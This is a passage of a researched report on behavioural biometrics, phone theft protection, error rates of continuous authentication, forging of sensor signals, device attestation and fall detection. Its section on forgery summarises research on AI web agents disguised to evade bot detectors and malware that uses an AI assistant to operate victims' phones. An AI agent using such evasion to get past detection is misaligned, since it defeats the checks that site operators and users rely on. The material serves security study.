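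Banks have adopted the idea on a large scale. BioCatch, which scores the behaviour of people using online banking, runs at three of the four largest American banks, according to Pape's *What Visa's $2.4B BioCatch deal means for your bank* (2026). PYMNTS's *Visa Acquires BioCatch to Enhance Fraud Detection* (2026) reports that Visa completed its purchase of BioCatch on 1 December 2026. According to FinWave Japan's *Visa、12月1日にBioCatchの買収完了、行動起点の不正検知を決済サービスへ統合* (2026), BioCatch serves more than 400 financial institutions and covers 20 billion sessions a month, collecting over 3,000 data points about how people type, move the mouse and handle their phones.

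The customer does nothing to set this up. According to Forrester's *Visa To Acquire Behavioral Biometrics Specialist BioCatch For $2.4 Billion*, BioCatch collects its signals through JavaScript on the bank's website and code inside the bank's app. The signals include hesitation, which may help to spot a customer who is acting on a fraudster's instructions. Visa claims that the models can pick up signs of coercion, but this is a claim about the customer's condition, which is much harder to establish than identity.

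BioCatch also tries to catch people who open accounts under stolen names. The bank has never seen the real person type, so it has no profile to check against. The software presumably compares the applicant with other applicants, for instance by noticing hesitation over a date of birth. A bank's score can therefore measure either how much someone differs from a known customer or how much they resemble a criminal, and the second kind of score can count against someone using their real identity.

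Phone makers have been more modest. Google's *Protect your personal data against theft* describes Android's Theft Detection Lock, which uses motion sensors, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth to detect that somebody has grabbed the phone and run, cycled or driven away, and then locks the screen. It detects the theft without modelling how the owner walks. To avoid annoying people, it may not trigger when the phone has a stable Wi-Fi or Bluetooth connection, so a theft at the owner's home could well go undetected. Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) announced that, after a trial in Brazil, the lock would be on by default for phones that come with Android 17, upgrade to it or are reset while running it.

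Apple has been developing a similar lock. Mendes (2026), in *iOS 27.2 beta 2 reveals new details about anti-snatching feature*, found further traces of it in test software in September, before Apple had announced it. According to 9to5Mac, which published his report, the signals include the phone's accelerometer readings and its distance from a paired Apple Watch. The watch is a clever addition because it is usually still on the owner's wrist when the phone is not in her hand.

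Devices rely more on familiar places to recognise their owners. Apple introduced Stolen Device Protection after thieves learned to watch people enter their passcodes in bars, then steal their phones and empty their bank accounts. According to Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone*, anyone away from familiar places such as home and work must use a face or fingerprint, not the passcode, to open saved passwords. To change the Apple Account password, they must pass that check, wait an hour and pass it again. MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 Enables Stolen Device Protection by Default for All iPhones* (2026) reported in February that Apple would turn the feature on by default for everyone.

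Android's equivalent is Identity Check, for which the owner lists trusted places herself. It now also covers banking apps that use Android's standard fingerprint and face prompt (Stanetsky, Ferracioli and colleagues, 2026, *New Android Theft Protection Feature Updates*).

Both features treat a familiar place as evidence that the owner is present, so they share the weakness of the Wi-Fi ratio. At home, the passcode is enough by default, so a housemate or partner who knows it faces none of the extra checks, though an iPhone owner can choose to require them everywhere.

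These phone features use movement and location to detect when someone else might have the phone, then require a face or fingerprint scan. None of them recognises anyone by touch or gait. This approach is sensible because locking by mistake delays the owner by a second or two, whereas misidentifying her could shut her out of her own phone.

### On the phone or on a server

The comparison can run on the phone itself, or the phone can send its measurements to a company's servers. Theft Detection Lock runs on the phone, according to Stanetsky and colleagues. Stolen Device Protection depends on a list of significant places, which Apple stores only on the device, according to the Apple news site Six Colors. Bank scoring almost certainly happens on servers. Visa has not said so, but it does say that BioCatch improves its scores with patterns from all the banks in its network, which would be hard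 to do without gathering data in one place.

Cloud-based models also still dominate academic work, according to *A Systematic Review of Context- and Behavior-Aware Adaptive Authentication in Mobile Environments* (Podapati, Nigam and Das, 2025), which covers 41 studies. Limited computing power on phones is becoming a weaker reason to use servers. The face network that Palmetshofer and colleagues used takes up 16 megabytes, and the touch system of Ling and colleagues needs about 45 milliseconds per check, though on a desktop processor considerably faster than a phone's. Federated learning is a compromise in which each phone trains a shared model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model, so the recordings stay on the phone.

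If everything stays on the phone, no company builds up a record of how the owner walks and types. But her family can't see the result either, because the phone shows it only by locking or unlocking the screen. For her father to see "this is probably your daughter" on his own phone, her phone would have to send out the score, and software that can send it to him can also send it to others.

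## How accurate is passive recognition in everyday use?

A father whose phone shows "this is probably your daughter" would need to know how often that message is wrong. Published error rates vary widely. Georgiev, Eberz and colleagues (2022) found in *FETA* that papers on recognising people by how they swipe had reported equal error rates (EERs) from 0% to 22.1%. Better software explains some of that range, but much of it comes from how the researchers ran their tests.

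### Why the early figures were too good

The FETA team, at the University of Oxford, examined 30 papers published since 2012, each based on its own set of swipe data. The typical paper had 40 volunteers and two recording sessions. Every paper had at least one flaw that inflated its results or made them hard to check.

The most common problem was that the same volunteers helped train the system and then posed as thieves in the test, which happened in 80% of the papers. Many systems learn to recognise a phone's owner by comparing her swipes with other people's, and researchers usually took those from the other volunteers. The software had therefore already seen each thief's swipes labelled "not the owner", which would never happen with a real thief. In a group of 40 people, this lowered the equal error rate (EER) by about 2.6 percentage points.

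Another flaw was training the software on swipes made after the ones it was tested on. A real phone learns Anna's swipes first and has to recognise her on later days. Some researchers instead mixed all her sessions together and picked training swipes at random, so the software had often seen swipes from the same few minutes as the test swipes. Georgiev and colleagues got an EER of 6.4% this way, and about 10% when they trained on some sessions and tested on others.

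Mixing phone models also made recognition look more accurate. A thief uses the victim's own phone, but in many studies the volunteers used different models, which record swipes slightly differently. The team's software could tell which of nine iPhone models a swipe came from 44% of the time, against 11% for guessing, so some of the measured accuracy came from recognising phones rather than people. For iPhone 7 owners, the EER was 8.7% when the group included other models and 11.8% when everyone had an iPhone 7.

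To measure these effects, the team collected nearly 1.2 million swipes from 515 people. Of these, 470 used their own iPhones for up to 31 days, scrolling through an imitation social media feed and counting objects in a picture gallery. The other 45 did similar tasks in person on three Android phones. The researchers then ran the same kind of software on groups of 40 iPhone users. The EER was 4.9% with all three flaws and 13.8% without them, a gap of 8.9 points. Three other kinds of machine-learning software showed gaps of 9 to 10 points.

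The 13.8% figure is for a single swipe, and averaging several swipes would lower it. In the team's standard test, the EER fell from 8.2% for one swipe to 5.9% for two and below 3% for twelve. Researchers usually pick the threshold after seeing the test results, another shortcut that makes error rates look lower. When the team chose the threshold from the training data, as a phone maker would have to, the EER rose from 8.7% to 10.2%.

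### Have later studies done better?

Ling and colleagues, for example, avoided the worst flaws when testing their touch system, which has an equal error rate of 0.27%. They tested it on new people and gave everyone the same model of phone. But they had only 38 participants, and the phone was an LG Nexus 5, which went on sale in 2013.

Ling and colleagues retested eight of the 38 participants every week for five weeks, and the EER ranged from 0.27% to 1.08%. The EER was 1.48% when people pressed while walking and 1.24% when they pressed with a wet finger. These low rates are good evidence that a phone could recognise its owner as she unlocks it, but they don't show that it could do so as she scrolls, because all the presses were deliberate.

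Dibya, Minar and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication*, achieved an equal error rate (EER) of 3.77% when recognizing people by their typing. They used data from 2009, in which 133 people typed the phrase "greyc laboratory" repeatedly over 110 days. They trained the software on each person's early sessions and tested it on the later ones. But the training data included all 133 people, so the software was never tested against an impostor whose typing was new to it.

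When the researchers ranked the software's inputs by importance, the day of the week came first. They suggest that people type differently on Mondays and Fridays. A simpler explanation is that participants tended to come in on the same days each week, so the software partly learned their timetables, which would not help it detect a thief. The paper also gives two incompatible figures, 96.87% and 88.26%, for the share of genuine attempts the system accepts when it lets in 5% of impostors. The 3.77% figure is therefore probably too optimistic.

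Free typing is a more relevant test of passive recognition than a fixed phrase, because people don't type one phrase all day. Dibya and colleagues reported an equal error rate of 10.05% on free typing by 75 people. With the threshold set to let in 5% of other people's attempts, the system refused the owner 16.5% of the time. Software trained on the fixed phrase did much worse on free typing, with accuracy falling from at least 96% to 33%.

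The strictest test of typing recognition also found the highest error rates. Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, had 85 people type 40 passwords, four times each, once a week for eight weeks. They tested their software only on people whose typing was not in its training data. When comparing typing from the same week, the best of four methods had an equal error rate (EER) of 14.6%, and the worst had 27.2%. They note that they trained two of the methods, including the best, on modest hardware, and that a larger group of typists would probably improve the results.

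Researchers know less about recognising people by their walk. Most published work on gait has used video, floor sensors or devices strapped to the legs or torso. *Walking Fingerprinting Using Wrist Accelerometry During Activities of Daily Living in NHANES* (2025) applies gait recognition to wrist recordings of everyday life from an American health survey that covers more than 5,000 people every two years. According to the paper, this is the first known attempt to identify people by gait in such data. The software first has to detect when someone is walking, whereas laboratory studies can ask people to walk. Wrist recordings are also noisier, so systems average over several strides, according to *Prayer-Gait-Auth* (2026), a paper on recognising people by their movements in Islamic prayer. It describes an earlier smartwatch study that tested 60 people, on the same day and across days.

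The evidence on context signals, such as Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, is mixed. Lantzos and colleagues kept false alarms below 1%, but they tested only one phone. They cite an older study that identified people up to 93% of the time over 19 months from the Wi-Fi networks their phones joined. This method would presumably be less accurate within one household.

The gap between laboratory and everyday accuracy is clearest for face recognition. When volunteers sat at a table and typed on a phone, Palmetshofer and colleagues' system never wrongly locked them out. When 24 of them then used their own phones for five minutes at a time, wherever they happened to be, the system locked the owner out in 27 of 121 recordings (22.3%). In 21 of those 27, the owner's face was partly hidden or out of view, for example because they were eating or wearing a hat.

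### Drift, new devices and shared ones

A model of the owner becomes less accurate as the owner's behaviour changes. In Parkinson and colleagues' experiment, all four methods got worse as the gap between enrolment and testing grew. After seven weeks, the best method's EER had risen from 14.6% to 25.5% and the worst method's from 27.2% to 37.1%. The chance of an error grew by about 1.7 percentage points a week. Fingerprints are far more stable. A study cited in the paper, covering more than 15,000 people over as long as 12 years, found hardly any loss of accuracy.

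Other data suggest slower drift. Dibya and colleagues found that two thirds of the people who typed "greyc laboratory" changed their speed measurably over 110 days, yet the EER of a simple matching method stayed at about 18.5% for 90 days. The drift may have been slower because these people typed the same phrase repeatedly, while the volunteers in Parkinson's study typed each of 40 passwords only four times a week and may still have been learning them. In a third typing dataset, accuracy was 95.03% when the software trained on a mixture of sessions and 86.41% when it was tested on a later session.

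The obvious remedy is to re-enrol people periodically, as Parkinson and colleagues recommend. Software can also update the model automatically, but the model may then learn from anyone who uses the phone regularly. If a teenager plays games on his mother's phone every evening, her model may gradually come to include him.

A model built from two people's behaviour on a shared device will tend to accept both. Sharing can also contaminate research data. Georgiev and colleagues warn that large collections of swipes from public apps may include swipes by children whose parents handed them the phone. They reminded their own remote participants not to do this, but could not check.

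Changing devices can greatly affect passive recognition. In *Transfer Learning of Keystroke Dynamics for Cross-Device User Authentication*, Kaluarachchi, Kandanaarachchi and colleagues (2026) took models of how 114 people typed on a phone and adapted them to a tablet. The equal error rate (EER) was 14.2%, and each decision needed 150 keystrokes. The adaptation also needed about 4,000 keystrokes from each owner on the tablet, so it would not work on the first day. The test may also overstate accuracy, because the impostors in both training and testing came from the same group of participants.

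Accuracy drops less when people switch between similar devices. Partway through Parkinson and colleagues' experiment, a Covid lockdown moved the volunteers from university computers to their own, and the chance of an error rose by only half a percentage point. Both were ordinary computers, whereas people hold a phone and a tablet quite differently. Even among phones, the model affects accuracy. When the same 45 people swiped on two similar-looking Android phones, Georgiev and colleagues measured an EER of 14.4% on one and 17.3% on the other.

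An injury causes a similar problem to changing devices. Ling and colleagues tested the thumb, index and middle fingers and found an EER below 1% for each. But they enrolled each finger separately, so the result doesn't show that the system would recognise an owner who had cut her thumb and switched to another finger. She would probably have to enrol again, and so might someone whose grip had changed after a stroke.

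### Who is misrecognised more often?

An average error rate can hide large differences between people. In Georgiev and colleagues' standard test, the equal error rate averaged 8.4%, with a standard deviation between users of 5.6 percentage points. For someone one standard deviation worse than average, the system would be wrong about 14% of the time. Parkinson and colleagues' statistical model implies a similar spread between typists, of roughly 5 to 6 points. A family cannot tell in advance whether the software will recognise their relative badly.

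Older people are a particular concern. Participants were aged 21 to 60 in Ling and colleagues' study and 20 to 64 in Palmetshofer and colleagues' study, so neither included anyone near Nancy Guthrie's age. Arthritis, a tremor or a walking stick could make someone's movements vary more from day to day, which would raise the error rate. But a distinctive gait could also make a person easier to recognise, so the overall effect is uncertain. The studies of drift can't settle the question because they followed people for months at most, and ageing takes decades.

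Some disabled people produce too little of the signal that passive recognition needs. Somebody who uses a wheelchair has no gait to measure, and somebody who dictates messages types very little. A system that combines several behaviours could rely on other behaviours, but it would have less evidence about these users than about others.

### What an error rate means over a day

Even a small error rate adds up when recognition is continuous. Suppose a system checks its user once a minute for the 16 hours she is awake, or 960 times a day. The table shows how often it would wrongly refuse her at various error rates.

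| Test | Owner wrongly refused | Refusals in 960 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Seated thumb press (Ling and colleagues) | 0.27% | 3 |
| Fixed phrase (Dibya and colleagues) | 3.77% | 36 |
| Illustrative rate | 5% | 48 |
| Free typing, equal error rate (Dibya and colleagues) | 10.05% | 96 |
| Single swipe, realistic test (Georgiev and colleagues) | 13.8% | 132 |
| Free typing, 5% of others accepted (Dibya and colleagues) | 16.5% | 158 |
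| Passwords seven weeks after enrolment, best method (Parkinson and colleagues) | 25.5% | 245 |

The totals would be right only if there were something to measure every minute. Nobody types or swipes all day, so the real numbers would be lower, but the system would also have no evidence for much of the day about who had the phone.

Three refusals a day are tolerable for a lock that opens with a fingerprint, but less so if each one sends an alert to a parent. If the errors occurred at random, 93% of days would include at least one.

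Errors don't fall at random, though. They cluster, because whatever causes one refusal usually lasts for a while. An owner who is walking home in gloves will fail check after check until she takes them off. This matters because the usual way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several refusals in a row. Suppose the false reject rate is 5% and the system raises an alarm after three consecutive refusals:

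- If the errors are independent, there will be about one false alarm every nine days.
- If a refusal is followed by another 60% of the time, there will be about seven false alarms a day.

The owner is refused 48 times a day in both cases. The 60% figure is invented, but clustering always has an effect in this direction. A thief would also produce a cluster, so the father cannot dismiss one as noise.

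Waiting for more swipes also gives an intruder more time. Georgiev and colleagues found that 20 swipes took about 14 seconds. During the intruder's first few swipes, the average still consists mostly of the owner's earlier ones, so the system is very likely to accept the intruder. In 14 seconds an intruder could open a message but would hardly have time to empty a bank account.

Palmetshofer and colleagues measured this trade-off in everyday use. When they lowered the trust level at which the phone locks from 0.5 to 0.4, the share of recordings with a wrongful lockout fell from 22.3% to 8.3%, but the average time to lock out an intruder rose from 9 seconds to 20. An owner who used her phone for four hours a day in similar conditions would be wrongly locked out in about 11 of the 48 five-minute stretches at the stricter setting and 4 at the looser one, often enough that many people would turn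 the feature off.

### How this compares with the official standard

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) set accuracy limits for biometrics used to log in to government systems. A biometric system must wrongly match at most one impostor attempt in 10,000, and it must meet that limit for all demographic groups, including by sex and skin tone where these affect accuracy. It should also refuse genuine users less than 5% of the time. The guidelines count typing rhythm, gait and the angle at which someone holds a phone as biometrics, but they ban voice comparison.

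NIST's limit of one false match in 10,000 is 0.01%. The 0.27% rate reported by Ling and colleagues is 27 times that limit, and the 5% false accept rate at which Dibya and colleagues tested free typing is 500 times it. Parkinson and colleagues calculated how often a stricter threshold would reject the owner. With false matches limited to 1%, still 100 times NIST's limit, their four methods rejected between 80% and 95% of genuine attempts. At 0.1%, they rejected at least 94%.

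Most of these studies are also too small to show that a system meets the standard. To be 95% confident that the false match rate is below one in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 independent impostor attempts without an error. Palmetshofer and colleagues staged about 1,700 takeovers of everyday phones in which the owner had not already been locked out, and their system caught every intruder. The same two dozen people appeared repeatedly, so these attempts weren't independent. Even if they had been, the result would be compatible with an error rate of one in 600.

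Under NIST's rules, even a biometric that meets the limit must be combined with a physical device that the user has, partly because the false match rate covers only people who aren't trying to imitate the owner. Users must also have an alternative that isn't biometric.

NIST is more lenient about continuous authentication. Temoshok and colleagues allow organisations to use typing rhythm and location to look for fraud after login, without setting a required accuracy. If something looks wrong, the organisation should make the user log in again, end the session or notify its staff. Even a fairly inaccurate signal can be useful here, because a false alarm delays the customer by a few seconds. A false alarm is much worse for a father whose daughter isn't answering her phone, since he has no equally quick way to check on her.

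## Can the signals be forged?

Most published error rates come from tests in which strangers use a phone in their own way, without trying to imitate its owner. A kidnapper or fraudster has a reason to imitate the owner, and a teenager who isn't where she told her father she would be has a reason to fake her location. What each can falsify depends on what they control.

### Four kinds of attacker

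A remote scammer, such as the man who rang Deborah Del Mastro, has only public data. Her daughter Sarah's position on a shared map comes from Sarah's phone through Sarah's account, and he controls neither. He can text the family a fake screenshot of the map, or say that he has thrown her phone away, but a parent can still open the real map.

Someone who knows her account password may be able to sign in on another phone and make that phone the source of her position, though many services also require a code from a device she already uses. Once signed in, he can make her appear to be wherever he leaves the second phone. He can also read her past movements, which matters a great deal if he is a controlling partner. The password doesn't give him her fingerprint or her way of typing.

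Someone who has her phone can give a false location for her by carrying it around or leaving it somewhere. If he knows her PIN, he can text "home safe" from her number. If he also knows the code for her watch, he can wear it, and her father will see the wrong person's healthy pulse.

An attacker with software on her phone doesn't have to be near her. *New Android malware uses fake low-battery warnings to steal financial data* (Steele, 2026) describes TZRat, which the security company ESET discovered in late September. It can track the phone's location, record sound, take photos and capture the screen, and it hides this behind a fake blank screen, update or low-battery warning. Software like this shows its operator the true signals, which helps him make convincing false ones. Changing the signals is harder because Android normally isolates apps from one another, but some software can do it.

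### Passing for a human

A forger can imitate the owner after watching her, replay a recording of her or generate artificial data with AI. *LABBA* (Halim, Chekole and Zhou, 2026) lists all of these among the common attacks on behavioural biometrics. Most recent tests of generated behaviour check whether the input came from any human at all, which is easier than checking whether it came from the owner, as a family would want to know.

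Criminals already imitate human typing in a crude way. *New Android Malware Herodotus Mimics Human Behaviour to Evade Detection* (ThreatFabric, 2025) describes Herodotus, banking malware active in Italy and Brazil that lets a criminal operate someone's phone remotely. Such malware usually fills in text all at once, which looks mechanical. Herodotus enters one character at a time, with random pauses of 0.3 to 3 seconds. ThreatFabric, a security company, expects this to fool systems that only measure typing speed, but not systems that compare the typing with how the customer usually types.

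Condrey (2026), in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, made much better copies. He targeted software that tries to tell whether a student typed an essay or a program inserted it. He trained five classifiers on 13,000 human typing sessions and 5,000 crude automated ones, and they separated the two perfectly. He then forged the rhythm of human typing. One method drew pauses at random from real typing, another matched its averages, and a third used a small neural network. At least 99.8% of the forgeries passed as human. The network took about half an hour to train on a consumer graphics card, and none of the methods needed data about a particular person.

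Stricter settings didn't make the check reliable. On the main measure, how much the pauses vary, a setting that rejected 16.3% of real people still let through 59% of the neural network's forgeries. A setting that rejected 32.6% of real people still let through 44%.

Condrey's classifiers were not trained on good forgeries. In *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk*, Lotto, Marchiori and Conti (2026) trained theirs on forgeries, aiming to catch USB devices that pose as keyboards and type malicious commands. To make the forgeries, they kept the text of 18,816 human typing sessions and replaced the timings using a dozen generators. They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a forgery as more suspicious than a human session, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

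After 70 keystrokes, Lotto and colleagues' best mixed training gave scores of about 0.9 or higher against all but two generators. Those two, which scored about 0.71, were fairly simple methods that reuse patterns from real timings. The most elaborate neural networks were easier to catch. Detection depended most on whether the training had included a similar kind of forgery, and a detector trained on one kind often failed on another. All the tests were run offline, without a physical device, so the results don't show how often such a detector would mistake a real typist for a forgery in daily use.

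Research on AI agents that browse the web shows how quickly a defence can become outdated. In May, *FP-Agent* (Wang, 2026) found that typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished seven such agents from people. Its detector caught all seven, while bot detection from Cloudflare, a large internet company, caught one.

In July 2026, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues reported in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* that they had detected every agent session at five levels of disguise, including replays of real people's cursor movements. The disguises failed because the automation software left out small events that a physical mouse produces. The detectors needed a separate category for agents. Three detectors with only "human" and "bot" categories classified 30% to 39% of the agents as human.

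In November, *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) presented an agent with a modified browser that closes such gaps. Its typing and mouse movements come from models trained on recordings of people. Wang's detector labelled it human in all 30 sessions, and the agent got past the defences in 71 of 80 tests on protected websites.

The imitation still had flaws. Detectors trained on the agent's output scored about 0.7 on the same scale as above, compared with more than 0.99 for older imitators. The agent's timing between actions was also too regular. When a form revealed a new field, the agent reacted after 3.3 to 4.2 seconds, while people took 2.2 to 9 seconds.

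### Passing for one particular person

Imitating a specific owner is harder than imitating people in general. Condrey lists four earlier attacks on systems that recognise individuals by their typing, with success rates from 20% to more than 60%. Two of them required the target's typing profile. Even a 20% success rate is too high for a lock that allows several attempts.

Touch has held up better, though against different attacks. Ling and colleagues tested their touch system against artificial replicas, people imitating the owner, and "puppet" attacks, in which the attacker presses the owner's own finger to the screen. It accepted fewer than 0.90% of these attempts. These attacks all used the touchscreen, so the result doesn't cover software that feeds fake touches to an app. An attacker who forces the owner to unlock the phone doesn't need to forge anything.

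The best evidence on combining signals comes from gait. *SyncGait* (2025) describes a way for a delivery drone to recognise a customer from a distance as she walks. Her phone sends its motion data, and the system checks whether the data match her usual gait and whether they match the drone's video of the person walking. The researchers tested each check separately and then both together:

| Attack | Accepted by the video check | Accepted by the gait check | Accepted by both |
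|---|---|---|---|
| Relaying the owner's real motion data | 0.78% | 99.93% | 0.78% |
| Using the owner's device | 99.73% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Relaying her data and imitating her walk | 0.80% | 99.94% | 0.80% |
| Using her device and imitating her walk | 99.75% | 0.82% | 0.82% |

Each attack defeats one check almost completely, leaving the combined system only as strong as the other check. Combining the checks works because the attacker does not control the drone's camera. But most of what a father sees about his daughter comes from one phone, so a second signal from that phone may add no protection against someone who controls it.

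A pulse is difficult to fake at the sensor. *Know Me by My Pulse* (2025), a study of recognising people by wrist pulse, argues that imitating a live pulse, measured in several colours of light, would probably require a custom artificial arm. It also suggests defending against forgery by changing the light pattern unpredictably, checking that the pulse matches the tiny wrist movements each heartbeat causes, and flagging any stretch of the signal that software can't reconstruct accurately. But an attacker can bypass the sensor by using software on the phone to give the app an invented heart rate.

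### Feeding an app false readings

Yadav, Maurya and colleagues (2025) built WhiteLie to protect users by giving Android apps false data. Many apps crash or refuse to work if the user won't share her location or contacts. WhiteLie lets her grant the permission and then supplies invented data. With Uber, for example, she can order a cab to a place she chooses without revealing where she is.

WhiteLie changes the data Android returns to an app. It works in the phone's memory while the app is running, so the user doesn't have to replace the operating system or remove its built-in restrictions. In a test on one Samsung phone with Android 12, 70 apps ran for 20 minutes each. WhiteLie falsified the data for 78% of the 678 permissions the apps had requested, and the apps didn't use the rest during the test. No app crashed or detected the change, and Google's tampering check didn't flag it.

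Forging signals also works as a defence. GyroSec, an app that infers where someone is tapping from the phone's movements, was right 81% of the time. When WhiteLie fed it constant readings, its accuracy fell to 5%.

The same trick undermines continuous authentication, which relies on sensor readings coming from the person using the phone. Yadav and colleagues argue that an attacker could replay data recorded while the owner was using the phone, and they name two research systems that WhiteLie can bypass, one based on movement and one on voice. Recording the movement is easy because Android lets apps read motion sensors without asking the user.

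An app that relies on a phone's sensors also relies on whoever set up the phone. On a family map, the person most likely to forge a location is the phone's owner, such as a daughter who wants to appear to be at the library. She may have a good reason if the person watching the map is dangerous. A criminal who wanted to forge her location would first need similar control over her phone.

### What device attestation covers

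Device attestation lets an app's server check a device before trusting its data. The device's hardware signs a statement that the device and its software are genuine. *Secure your apps with App Attest* (Apple, 2026) describes Apple's version. The device's security chip creates a secret key, and Apple certifies that the key belongs to a genuine Apple device running an unmodified copy of the app. The app uses the key to sign important messages. Each signature includes a counter, so the server can detect when someone resends an old message.

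Android's equivalent is Play Integrity. According to Google's *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration*, it lets an app check whether the user got it from Google Play, whether anyone has modified it, and whether the device is certified. On Android 13 and later, it can also check for recent security updates, and Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* adds that all its verdicts on those versions must use hardware-backed signals. Yadav and colleagues tested WhiteLie on Android 12, so it's uncertain whether the attack would pass the newer checks. It might, because confirming that a phone started up with genuine software reveals little about what happens in an app's memory afterwards.

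Attestation would stop a scammer who wrote a fake copy of a family's location app and sent invented positions from his own computer. It wouldn't show who has the phone, since a genuine iPhone in a kidnapper's pocket passes every check. It also wouldn't show that a sensor is measuring the right thing. A genuine watch reports the pulse of whoever is wearing it, and a phone that receives fake satellite signals will sign the wrong position.

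According to Apple's *Assessing fraud risk*, a modified app on an unmodified device can't produce valid signatures, but an attacker who modifies the operating system might get around this. Apple considers that difficult and unlikely to cause widespread fraud.

In *How can a compromised device pass attestations*, a thread Lou started on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer said that someone can set up one device to get valid attestations from the real app and pass them to fake copies on other devices. To expose a device that serves many others, Apple provides an approximate count of the keys each device has registered in the past 30 days. This helps a company fighting game cheats, but a kidnapper with one victim needs only one key, so the count would look normal.

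### Is it too expensive to forge everything?

Defenders of behavioural checks can reply that forging one signal may be easy, but forging many that agree with one another is hard. In a faked record of a daughter's walk home, her position has to move at walking pace, her step count has to rise with it, the Wi-Fi networks have to belong to the right streets, and her pulse should climb on the hill. One contradiction could expose the forgery. Nilforushan and colleagues found something similar with their agent. Changing only the browser or only the behaviour left traces, and only changing both evaded every check they tested.

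Checking that several signals agree is a good defense against someone who has to fake each one separately, but a weak one against someone who controls the phone. WhiteLie falsifies location, motion and sound with the same tool, so most of the effort goes into getting control, and each extra signal adds little. The false signals still have to agree, but a forger can avoid most of that work by replaying signals recorded on a real afternoon. Software also has to check for contradictions to catch a forgery, and a shared map that shows only a dot doesn't.

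AI is already making the signals easier to produce, as Condrey's half hour of training shows, and it is starting to reduce the work of running an attack. *New 'RatHat' Android Malware Leverages AI to Steal Financial Data* (Poireault, 2026) describes malware that sends the layout of the victim's screen to a generative AI assistant, which works out where to tap and when to scroll. RatHat's operators still have to trick people into installing a fake app, although a cloned voice asking a daughter to install it might make that easier.

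Forging a daughter's signals is currently rarely worth the trouble. Del Mastro's callers got their money without tampering with Sarah's phone. Criminals with malware on her phone could target her bank account directly, as TZRat, RatHat and Herodotus are designed to do. Forgery could become more worthwhile if families came to treat the map as proof.

### How much trust survives each attacker

The table assumes that the family looks at the signals on its own devices, not at a picture someone has sent.

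| Attacker | Signals that he can falsify | Trust that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Remote scammer with public data | None, only pictures of them and claims about them | Nearly all: the signals are as good as they were before he called |
| Someone with the account password | Shared location, and messages sent from the account | Little for location until she changes the password, but most for a fingerprint or face unlock on her own phone |
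| Someone holding the phone or watch | Location, movement, familiar networks and, with the codes, PIN unlocks and pulse | None for those signals, but a good deal for face, finger, touch or gait if a system checks them |
| Someone with software on the phone | Potentially anything the phone reports, depending on how much control the software has | Little for the phone, but most for a device he doesn't control, such as a neighbour's doorbell camera |

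## Can device signals show that someone is hurt or threatened?

A father who sees true readings from the watch his daughter is wearing and the phone in her pocket still doesn't know whether she is unhurt and free, because no sensor measures that. Engineers have therefore built systems that look for signs of trouble, such as the jolt of a fall or a missed daily check-in. These work tolerably well for some injuries, but the evidence that they work for threats is much weaker.

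### Falls

During a fall, a motion sensor's readings dip as the body drops, spike when it hits the ground, and often go flat while the person lies still. Software looks for this pattern in short stretches of data, about three seconds long in the tests in *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks* (Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues, 2026). The paper gives typical spikes of less than 1.8 times normal gravity for walking, up to about 2.5 times for climbing stairs, and more for a hard fall. But someone who drops into an armchair can produce a bigger spike than someone who slides off the edge of a bed.

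Fall-detection software learns from examples, and real falls are scarce. Recording 100 of them would take about 100,000 days of monitoring, so most detectors are trained on volunteers who fall on purpose in a laboratory. Aderinola and colleagues trained six detectors on simulated falls, then tested them on 150 real falls, mostly by older people, who wore a sensor on the lower back. The detectors found 94% to 99% of the simulated falls but only 24% to 67% of the real ones. They relied on a hard impact, as in the simulated falls, and many real falls were gentler.

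Training on real falls helped a great deal. The most sensitive detector then found 89% of the falls, and 78% of its alarms were correct. But the test covered only 50 hours, made up of 20-minute recordings that each contained a fall. At those rates, the detector would have raised roughly 38 false alarms, or 12 in a 16-hour day. The number could be lower on an ordinary day, which may contain less vigorous movement than the minutes around a fall. A watch would probably do worse than a sensor on the back, because arms move much more.

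Most published accuracy figures measure whether software can recognise a fall, not how often it would raise a false alarm during a normal day. *costream* (2025), which proposes a stricter test, explains that researchers usually test the software on isolated snippets, each labelled as a fall or an ordinary activity. *MicroNAS* (2025) estimated the daily number of false alarms for a detector designed for people who have lost part of a leg. The detector would catch 97 of 100 falls and raise an estimated 936 false alarms a day, assuming two hours of movement.

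*Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis*, a review, describes a system by Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues that combined worn sensors with wireless beacons around the home. It detected 92% of falls and raised 0.65 false alarms a day, but the data included only 270 seconds of falling, so the 92% is uncertain. For consumer activity trackers, *Real-World Accuracy of Wearable Activity Trackers for Detecting Medical Conditions* could pool only two studies of fall detection. The pooled detection rate was 82%, but the share of non-falls that the devices correctly ignored could have been anywhere from 14% to 100%. The reviewers graded the evidence inconclusive.

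### Asking before calling for help

Real falls are so rare that even a good detector produces mostly false alarms, so manufacturers have the device ask the wearer. According to Popular Science's *The Apple Watch learned to detect falls* (2018), the watch calls the emergency services if the wearer doesn't respond within about a minute. *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices* describes the SmartFall app, which asks on the watch whether the wearer fell and whether she needs help. The second question matters because most people who fall can get up again.

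The same method makes much cruder signals usable. *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) presents a four-legged home robot for older people that starts a 60-second check when it sees someone lying down or with their eyes closed. Dozing off in a chair will trigger it. The person can end the check by saying "okay" or pressing a button, and the robot then does not check again until the nap ends. But a person who sleeps through the check sets off a false emergency.

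A jolt followed by no response to the device's "Are you OK?" prompt is much stronger evidence of injury than a jolt alone. The prompt doesn't help a captive, though, because her captor can answer it too.

### Emergency calls from ski slopes

Apple added Crash Detection to its phones and watches in 2022. It looks for signs of a severe car crash and calls emergency services if the user doesn't respond within 20 seconds, according to MacRumors (2023). Skiing, which its designers had not allowed for, soon set off false alarms.

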